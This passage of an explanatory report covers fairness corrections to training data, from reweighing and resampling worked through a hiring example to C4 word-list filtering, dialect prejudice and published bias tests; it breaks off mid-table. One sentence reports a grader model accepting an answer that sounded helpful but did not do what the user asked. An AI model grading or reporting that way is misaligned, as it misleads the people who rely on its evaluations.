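A developer who considers a difference between groups unfair can delete the protected attribute or correct the training data in other ways. Deleting the attribute alone often achieves little because other variables can act as proxies for it. Correcting records, labels or weights can narrow the difference, but most such corrections assume that the groups should have equal rates of favourable labels. Some of the apparent improvement can also come from worse results for one group.

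| Technique | What the developer changes | In the hiring example | Criterion it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The list of features | Drop the column for sex | Unawareness |
| Resampling | Which records the model sees, and how often | Copy the records of some hired women | Demographic parity, if it evens out the labels |
| Relabelling | The recorded answers | Change some women's labels to "hired" | Usually demographic parity |
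| Reweighing | How much each record counts | Count each hired woman 1.33 times | Demographic parity |
| Feature repair | The values of the features | Give men and women the same spread of years of experience | Demographic parity |

Every technique except deletion requires the developer to know who belongs to which group, so using them to correct for ethnicity in the EU requires Article 4a's permission to process sensitive data.

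### Deleting the protected attribute

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications warns about proxies for deleted attributes in the 2026 guidelines and asks businesses to discuss these potential biases with people from different backgrounds.

A model can infer an applicant's sex from a career gap. Suppose 50 of the 100 women in the hiring table have a gap of a year or more, mostly because of parental leave, and so do 10 of the 100 men. Recruiters hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women, regardless of career gaps. A model trained only on career gaps will score people with a gap at 33% (20 of 60 hired) and everyone else at 43% (60 of 140). The average score is 41.9% for men and 38.1% for women, so about a fifth of the original 20-point difference remains.

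The model can recover more if it is also given data on who plays football. In this table, 80 of the men and 20 of the women play, and career gaps are equally common among players and non-players of the same sex.

| | Men | Women | Hired | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, no career gap | 72 | 10 | 39 of 82 | 48% |
| Football, career gap | 8 | 10 | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| No football, no career gap | 18 | 40 | 21 of 58 | 36% |
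| No football, career gap | 2 | 40 | 13 of 42 | 31% |

Men now score 44.5% on average and women 35.5%. In the last row, 40 of the 42 people are women, and the model's score is almost the same as the women's hiring rate. The two men in that row get the same low score, although the firm hired half of all men. Real applications contain far more than two features, so a model may be able to infer sex much more reliably.

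The developer could delete the career gap and the hobby too. But each deletion may remove relevant information, such as how recently a person used a skill, and the next proxy may be harder to spot. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) mentions postcodes, employment history and spending patterns as proxies in credit scoring, and schools and extracurricular activities in hiring.

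Danesi and colleagues recommend training first on all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, so that the developer does not overlook patterns in minority groups. This makes sense if a feature means different things in different groups. For example, a career gap might usually mean parental leave for women and unemployment for men, and a model without data on applicants' sex would have to treat both kinds of gap alike. However, a hiring model that uses sex to score applicants may discriminate directly. A safer approach is to keep the attribute for testing and correcting the model but leave it out of the inputs.

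### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case of proxies in hiring is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014, which rated candidates from one to five stars. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the tool based on interviews with five people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations, each of which recognised about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs.

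Amazon's models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but the people interviewed said the programs might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The tool also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which a developer looking for words to delete would probably not think of.

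Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications retells the story in the Japanese appendix without naming the company, and says the company stopped because its improvements would have produced other discrimination. Dastin says instead that Amazon stopped because executives had lost hope for the project. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

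The case is therefore good evidence that removing a few obvious terms can leave proxies behind. It is weaker evidence that bias ended the project, and there are no published figures on how much the edits changed women's ratings.

### Resampling and balanced data sets

Resampling means leaving out some records or using others more than once. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports that resampling was the most common data correction among the projects it examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 21% of the projects used it.

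To remove the gap in the hiring table, the developer has to balance the labels within each sex, not just the numbers of men and women. The developer can do this in several ways.

| Change to the records | Men hired | Women hired | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 29 hired men | 21 of 71 | 30 of 100 | About 30% |
| Drop 10 hired men and 10 rejected women; copy 10 rejected men and 10 hired women | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
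| Drop 40 rejected women | 50 of 100 | 30 of 60 | 50% |

All three data sets satisfy demographic parity, but the criterion does not determine which rate is right. The choice matters little to a firm that ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs, but a lender that approves everyone above a certain score would make many more loans under the last method than under the first.

Dropping records also wastes data. Copying records instead avoids this but adds no new information, and a model may memorise details about the people whose records are repeated.

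Balancing works less well for images, because they contain many things that nobody has labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied two collections of pictures of people. Models had to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu. The researchers removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. They then trained a second model to guess the person's gender, first from the correct labels and then from the recognition model's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

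| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed correctly from the labels | 68% | 53% | 68% | 54% |
| Gender guessed correctly from the model's outputs | 70% | 63% | 77% | 75% |
| Excess over labels with random errors, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 score, a measure of accuracy | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

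Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but much less of it from the models' outputs. The researchers also added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model. The fourth row shows how much more information about gender the outputs contained than these altered labels, a difference the researchers call bias amplification. Balancing did not reduce it.

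Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details explain the result. A data set may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in those pictures, a model may associate children with cooking. Because children appear more often with women across the whole data set, the model may then predict cooking too often for women. A developer could also balance the pictures for children, but would first have to label the children, and other unlabelled details would remain.

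The experiment shows that balanced labels do not guarantee gender-neutral outputs. The remaining differences are not necessarily all unfair, since the outputs could reveal gender without leading to a worse decision about anyone. The researchers had more success when they changed the model itself, training it to recognise objects and activities while hiding gender from a second model. This reduced bias amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

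### Changing the labels

Relabelling corrects the recorded answers directly. In the hiring example, the developer could change ten women's labels from "not hired" to "hired" and ten men's from "hired" to "not hired", which would give both sexes a hiring rate of 40%.

Developers often choose these people by training a model on the original records, then changing the labels of the highest-scoring rejected women and the lowest-scoring hired men. This mainly affects borderline cases, but the model learned its ranking from the same recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters preferred women without career gaps, most of the ten women will have no gaps. *IFFair* (2025) mentions another method, in which researchers chose which labels to change using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The result depends on whether the graph is right.

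Other techniques change labels and features together. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) tested one of these, optimised pre-processing, in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*. It looks for changes that reduce the difference between groups without altering any person's record too much. It reduced the gap in favourable labels from 19.5 to 5.0 percentage points in the Adult income data, from 13.5 to 5.4 in the COMPAS data and from 7.5 to 5.2 in the German credit data.

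They also tested learned fair representations, which rebuild the records to make group membership hard to detect. This nearly eliminated the gap between groups in the COMPAS data, but the number of positive labels fell from 2,795 to 161. In the German data, all 1,000 people received a positive label, up from 700. The groups were then equal, but a lender cannot learn who is likely to repay from data in which everyone is a good risk. A developer who reported only the gap would miss these changes to the labels.

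### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps all the records and labels but makes some records count more than others in training. The weight of each record is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

P(group) is the group's share of the records, P(label) is the share of records with that label, and P(group, label) is the share with both. In the hiring table, half the applicants are men and the firm hired 40% of all applicants. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the records. They actually make up 25%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

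| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 50 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 40 |
| Rejected men | 50 | 30% | 25% | 1.20 | 60 |
| Hired women | 30 | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 40 |
| Rejected women | 70 | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 60 |

The weighted hiring rate is 40% for both sexes, so a model with sex as its only feature would give everyone a score of 0.4. The rates are equal because the numerator of the formula is the share that each combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated. Using the formula therefore means assuming that the rates ought to be equal. The weights would be the same whether the recruiters had rejected qualified women or fewer women had been qualified.

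Reweighing does not correct under-representation, because the average weight within each group is always 1, as the weighted totals of 100 men and 100 women show. If a small group has the same rate of favourable labels as everyone else, all its members get a weight of exactly 1. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), which applies the method to treatment for opioid addiction, nevertheless describes it as increasing the weight of subgroups with limited data.

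*BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that reweighing is simple and works with many kinds of model, as long as the model can use weights. If it can't, the developer can draw records at random with probabilities based on the weights. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, describes this form of reweighing.

The clearest evidence about who is harmed by reweighting comes from *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated an event, such as an illness, that affected 10% of one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other. Each data set covered 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and they repeated the simulation 3,000 times. The labels were accurate, so every difference between the groups was real. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a common type of model, when the group with the higher rate was a 20%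 minority.

| | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Minority members predicted to have the illness | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Minority cases that the model missed | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Majority cases that the model missed | About 41% | About 39% |
| Difference in missed cases, in points | 10.3 | 2.1 |

Reweighing made the groups more equal, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, an additional 82 per 10,000 members. The pattern held for all six types of model tested, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for each. One model, a decision tree, had almost no difference in missed cases between the groups before reweighing and a difference of 4.3 points afterward.

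Ionescu and colleagues explain that reweighing moves each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which is closer to the majority's rate. In this simulation, the overall rate was 10.7%, which was 0.7 points above the majority's rate and 2.8 points below the minority's, so the minority's predictions had to change more.

When the minority had the lower rate, reweighing cut its share of missed cases by 11.2 points. The researchers use postpartum depression to show why it matters which group has the lower rate. If the illness really is more common in an ethnic minority and doctors record it accurately, reweighing will hide some of that group's need. But if doctors screen minority patients less often, the records will show too few cases among them, and reweighing may partly correct the error. Developers have to know which situation applies before they use the method.

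The models in this simulation took each person's group as an input. Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect may differ when the developer has deleted that information and only proxies remain. They also suggest that developers who want to equalise missed cases could do so directly by setting a separate decision threshold for each group.

Correcting for one attribute can also make matters worse for another. Alvarez and colleagues warn that choosing fairness techniques without coordination may leave some protected groups worse off. Suppose 60 of the 100 women in the hiring table were younger and 40 were older, and the firm hired 30 of the younger women and none of the older ones.

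| | Hiring rate in the records | Rate after reweighing by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 40% |
| All women | 30% | 40% |
| Younger women | 50% | 61% |
| Older women | 0% | 0% |

Men and women now have equal hiring rates in the weighted data, but the whole benefit goes to younger women, whose hiring rate already matched the men's. The developer could calculate weights for combinations of sex and age instead, but the records contain no hired older women to give the extra weight to.

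### Repairing the features

Feature repair changes the inputs so that they no longer distinguish the groups. The best-known version, the disparate impact remover, gives each feature the same distribution in every group while keeping people's order within their group. Suppose three men have 4, 8 and 12 years of experience and three women have 2, 4 and 6. Averaging the values at each rank gives 3, 6 and 9 years for both sexes.

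Repairing the data this way makes sense if women have less experience only because they had fewer opportunities, and the best-placed woman is as capable as the best-placed man. It is hard to justify if the job requires the experience. In the example, a man with 4 years of experience now counts as having 3, and a woman with 4 years counts as having 6. The developer also has to repair new applicants' data in the same way. This means using each applicant's sex in the decision, which could be direct discrimination under EU law.

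Tests of feature repair have mostly been discouraging. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared corrections on synthetic records, generated from real data with noise added to protect privacy. The method corrected little and was consistently less effective than reweighing, although the benchmark used the same preparation steps for every correction, and these may not have suited feature repair. *The more the merrier* (2025) warns that removing all information about the sensitive attribute from the other features greatly reduces a model's ability to predict.

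Oldfield and colleagues also found almost no improvement from feature repair, and a perfect result from reweighing. These results are little evidence of how well either method works, because the researchers measured the gap in the labels before training any model. Feature repair does not change the labels, so it could not have changed that gap, while reweighing sets its weights to remove it. It would be more useful to test whether a model trained on the corrected data treats the groups more equally.

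### Does correcting bias reduce accuracy?

In its 2019 guidance, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 warned about accuracy without saying whether a fairness constraint raises or lowers it, but people often assume that accuracy must fall.

Rebalancing data usually makes a model less accurate on the original records. For the model that uses only the applicants' sex, reweighing raises the average squared error from 0.23 to 0.24. The effect on accuracy with new data is less predictable, and experiments have produced conflicting results.

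| Test | Data | Differences between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldfield and colleagues, reweighing | Adult income data | Most measures moved closer to zero | Similar, averaged over positive and negative cases |
| Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing | Simulated data with accurate labels | Gap in positive predictions roughly halved | Changed by less than 0.1 points |
| *Where to Intervene?*, reweighing | Synthetic data with privacy protection | Reduced | Lower, but less so than with other data corrections |
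| *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighing | Data with simulated biases | Second-best method in 9 of 16 cases, but only modest improvement | Lower in every scenario when trained on a fixed data set |
| Wang and colleagues, balancing | Two image collections | No reduction in bias amplification | Clearly lower, because fewer images remained |

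A correction can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, at least on some data. But some people can be worse off even when the average is unchanged, as the additional missed cases in the minority show. In the hiring example, suppose the model must answer yes or no, and originally accepts every man and rejects every woman. Its answers match the records for 50 men and 70 women, or 60% of applicants. After reweighing, all the scores are 0.4, so the model rejects everyone. Men and women are now treated equally, and accuracy is still 60%, because the answers again match the records for 50 men and 70 women.

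A more basic difficulty is that developers usually measure accuracy against the same labels they suspect of bias. In the earlier discrimination example, 50 men and 50 women were qualified, but the recruiters turned down 20 of the women. One model could copy the recruiters' decisions exactly, while another could select everyone who was qualified.

| | Agreement with the hiring records | Agreement with actual qualifications |
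|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the recruiters | 200 of 200 (100%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Model that selects all the qualified people | 180 of 200 (90%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

Fairness lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points when accuracy is measured against the records, but raises it by 10 points when measured against qualifications. Ionescu and colleagues make the same point about lending, where a model that approves more Black applicants may depart from past decisions because those decisions were discriminatory. But if the other 20 women were unqualified, the records would be right and the loss of accuracy would be real.

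To find out which is the case, the firm needs a measure that the recruiters did not influence. It could give all new applicants the same work test and compare the results with both models' recommendations, as long as the test is unbiased.

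## Can bias be filtered out of the text that language models learn from?

Filters can remove much of the openly offensive text from a language model's training data, but they cannot remove bias in general. They also discard harmless text by and about minorities, and they miss stereotypes that build up across many inoffensive sentences. Post-training has improved how models describe groups that a prompt names, but it has done much less to improve how they judge people who write in a minority dialect.

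### Why text is harder to correct than records

Most bias corrections for hiring or credit records need a label for each record and the group each person belongs to. Web pages usually have no label, and protected attributes are mostly implicit in text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who had written each page. They measured dialect instead, which is only a rough proxy for a writer's group. Many African Americans do not use African American English, for example, and some other people do.

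A language model's many uses can also require different data. For example, a model used for content moderation has to recognise slurs, but one that tutors children never needs to write them. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such a model in general. They instead propose rules for the process, with separate obligations for the companies that supply a model and those that deploy it.

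### How developers filter web text

Much web text is spam, placeholder text or pornography, and there is too much for people to read, so developers have to filter it automatically. Two well-documented collections show the usual steps. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains 365 million English documents from a 2019 copy of the web. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later collection.

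| Step | Example | Judgment involved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | RefinedWeb excludes 4.6 million listed domains and scores web addresses for suspicious words | Which sites and words are unacceptable |
| Detecting the language | C4 keeps a page only if a program is at least 99% sure that it is English | How far a dialect may differ from standard English |
| Word lists | C4 drops any page that contains a listed word | Which words are offensive in every context |
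| Toxicity classifiers | A model trained on people's ratings of comments scores each text | Whose ratings to trust |
| Quality scores | Some developers prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value | What good writing looks like |

"Toxic" here means hateful, obscene, threatening or similarly offensive. The word list was originally written to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, and it includes words such as "sex". A search engine loses little by not suggesting that word, but a filter that reuses the list to select training text also drops medical advice and court reports that contain it.

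### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%. To see whose English this affected, they assigned each document to its most likely dialect, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely variety | Documents removed by the word list |
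|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

They also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample read by hand, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

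Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, give reasons to treat the 42% with caution. They asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the same dialect model had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

The direction of the effect still seems right. Deas and colleagues found that filtering with the word list made every grammatical feature of African American English they measured less common. They also tested 16 newer filters, which use models to judge language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using formal writing as the standard does not always disadvantage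 a dialect.

The dialect would still be rare in C4 without the word list. Deas and colleagues found that it accounts for 0.07% of documents and would account for 0.11% without the list. Across the 12 collections they studied, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. They conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

More text in a dialect is not always better, either. The three speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. The speakers also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones. The word list had removed many such texts, so it did some of what its users wanted.

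Later work has found the same trade-off for other groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and tests the filters they describe. It concludes that filters reduce harmful content but make vulnerable groups even less visible in the data.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful prompts or answers in a chatbot. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a similar difference. A list of racist and misogynist slurs did not, because it contained no words about transgender people.

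Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged. This figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The filters also let harmful text through. Of the sentences that passed all four, one guardrail classed 2,948 as toxic or as harmful in how they represented people.

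Filters that look for bad words or hostile sentences cannot correct associations spread across a whole collection, and neither can China's limits on prohibited content. In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". A model trained on C4 showed the same preference when Dodge and colleagues asked it questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. The gap in the text was smaller in New York Times articles and absent from Al Jazeera's, so a different mix of sources might reduce it. However, Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's answers, and they doubted that anyone could control many biases at once by choosing sources.

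### Detoxification and minority dialects

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and make the trained model less toxic, which researchers call detoxification. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four such methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its word choice as it wrote, and one generated ten answers and kept the least toxic.

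They measured the side effects by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where n is the number of words or word fragments and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Lower is better.

One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This means the typical probability of the correct word fell to about 48% of its earlier value on the first group of tweets and 23% on the second. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. The strongest setting of the other steering method raised that ratio to almost 400.

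Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each variety. All four methods made the text less toxic. But when the tweet was in African American English, each method also made the model more likely to go off topic.

The cause was the labels. All four methods relied on comments that people had rated as toxic or harmless, and raters who do not know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. If 10% of comments in each dialect are really toxic, and raters also mark 20% of the harmless comments in African American English as toxic, the data will label 28% of comments in that dialect as toxic, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on this data will learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. Models learn to treat mentions of minorities the same way, because many toxic comments attack minorities.

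GPT-2 is obsolete, so these figures do not apply to current models. The underlying problem may have moved into post-training, where a reward model scores possible answers and the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American English lower and were about 4% less accurate on it.

### Dialect prejudice

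A model can also interpret a dialect correctly and still associate its speakers with worse traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), using a method from sociolinguistics. They gave 12 models a tweet in either African American English or Standard American English, in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". No prompt mentioned race, and in one set of tests the two versions of each tweet had the same meaning.

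They then asked the models directly about African Americans and compared these answers with the earlier ones. The table shows how favourable the five most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2, for GPT-3 and for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
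| The prompt only shows the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback greatly improved the open descriptions. The small change in the second row could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with "brilliant" when the prompt named them and with "lazy" when it showed only the dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

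The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 69% of defendants who used the dialect and 62% of the others. When sentencing imaginary defendants for first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 28% of those who used the dialect and 23% of the others.

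Hofmann and colleagues think that filters and human feedback remove open racism because developers know to look for it, while nobody had tried to remove the subtler kind. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 covers only one pair of models.

Newer research confirms the pattern and suggests a second cause. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten open-weight models to judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in Standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. The differences varied widely and were only modestly larger than those produced by irrelevant details, such as whether the person liked red or blue.

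Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for roommates, which does not look like a coherent stereotype. The models also predicted the two disadvantaged dialects worst, with perplexities of 243 for African American English and 195 for Nigerian Pidgin, compared with 71 for Standard American English. Part of the effect may come from unfamiliarity, which more and better text in these dialects could reduce. The models' outputs were also less negative for Nigerian Standard English, which they predicted best, than for Standard American English. With only four dialects to compare, this is weak evidence about the cause.

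### Keeping some toxic text

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model harder to correct. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on data filtered for toxicity generated less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering for quality increased the toxicity of the text that models generated.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested whether some toxic text could make later corrections more effective. They trained small language models, each with a billion parameters, on the same amount of text from C4, and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They tried several corrections on each model and used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of its answers from 0 to 100. Many of the test prompts were about minorities or disabled people.

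| Correction | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt that asks for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic. But after every correction, the model trained on it was less toxic than the model trained without it. The benefit was small when the correction was training on example answers and large when it was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The benefit generally shrank when 4chan text made up more than about 10% to 15% of the training data.

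Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than independent directions, so some directions overlap. If u is the direction for toxicity and v the direction for an unrelated concept, both of length 1, then moving a distance s along u also changes the other concept by s × (u · v). Suppressing toxicity by 10 units therefore changes the other concept by 8 units when the overlap u · v is 0.8, but by only 2 when it is 0.2.

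In a toy model, a feature overlapped less with others when the training data contained more examples of it. The larger models fit this account, because simple classifiers detected toxicity in their internal activity slightly more accurately after training with 4chan text. Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering reduced that ability more, and the reduction was larger in the model trained on 4chan text.

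This is good evidence that less toxic data does not always give a less toxic model. It does not show that developers should add abusive text to a much larger model's training data, which probably contains plenty already. The rating tool also measures toxicity rather than bias, so it can miss stereotypes that are politely worded.

### Changing the data or correcting the model later

Few researchers have changed pretraining data and measured social bias directly, because each test requires training a new model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut the computing time from more than 500 hours on a graphics processor to about 30 by using small models trained on 100 million words. Several known corrections affected these models much as they affected BERT, a larger model from 2018.

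In the main data experiment, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. For example, they would add "The nurse said he was tired" to match "The nurse said she was tired". This increased the size of the collection by 59%. They measured bias by how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% being neutral.

Bias normally grew early in training and then levelled off. The swapped sentences clearly limited this growth, and with enough training the model's grammar and general knowledge came close to the original model's. When Trhlik and colleagues duplicated the same number of random sentences instead, bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction came from balancing the genders rather than from repeating text.

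Swapping has a built-in fairness criterion, much as reweighing does for hiring records. In the earlier example of texts about engineers, it would raise women's share from 15% to 50%, twice their actual share of the profession.

The same team also corrected models after pretraining, for example by training them further on swapped sentences from Wikipedia. This reduced measured bias too, but usually made the models perform somewhat worse. They prefer to change the data first because later corrections may only hide a bias from simple tests. Their experiments cannot show whether this is true, because the team used similar tests for both approaches and much smaller models than today's chatbots.

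Research on larger models gives some support to the concern. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed models through the stages of post-training. When a prompt left out a person's gender, post-training made the models choose a woman more often across occupations, but the original model's stereotypes persisted. For example, if the share of women rose from 80% to 90% for nurses and from 10% to 20% for engineers, the gap between the two jobs would still be 70 percentage points.

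*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias in a trained model can also worsen others. It used 2,123 test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Only 78 concerned religion, so a score near 50% on that topic has a standard error of almost 6 points, and small changes could easily be due to chance.

Post-training data can have a stronger political slant than the web text used for pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified political documents in the training data of open models as left- or right-leaning. The pretraining collections had 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 4.5 and 6.3 in two post-training sets. Across policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (0.88). However, the one model with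 data available from every stage already leaned the same way before post-training. Political filtering would therefore have to cover both stages, and someone would have to decide what mix counts as neutral.

### What developers test

Leading developers now publish some bias tests in their models' system cards. A 2026 system card from Anthropic has separate sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

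BBQ consists of short stories with multiple-choice questions. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) explains that each question offers a stereotyped answer, its opposite and "unknown", and that each story has an ambiguous and a clear version. The ambiguous version might say that a firm interviewed a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, followed by the question of who was bad with computers. The right answer is "unknown". The clear version might add that the younger applicant could not open a file, which makes the younger applicant the right answer. Using both versions prevents a model from getting a perfect score by always answering "unknown".

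The US government's neutrality rules for the models it buys have made tests of political bias commercially important. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company compared six models on thousands of prompts and used an AI model to grade the responses. Fortune (2025) lists scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are mainly useful for understanding the test.

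A model can score highly for even-handedness by arguing equally well for whichever side the user requests, even if it doesn't usually present both sides. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers.

The score also depends on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

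OpenAI has its own test for political bias, which uses 500 prompts and is based on its rules for how ChatGPT should behave. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports a 30% reduction with GPT-5. It adds that OpenAI considers political bias an open research problem without an agreed definition. Two developers can therefore both report progress on political bias while measuring different things.

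### What the tests miss

All these tests ask models about groups or politics. A company that uses a model to sort job applications also needs to know how the model treats individual applicants, who rarely state their race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks of this kind, such as judging whether the person in a text seemed hireable.

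In one experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in short biographies. In the other, he rewrote 15 personal introductions and 20 messages from Standard American English into African American English without changing their content. The table shows the average difference in how often the models answered yes when asked whether someone was hireable.

| Change to the text | Difference in percentage points | Models with a difference in this direction |
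|---|---|---|
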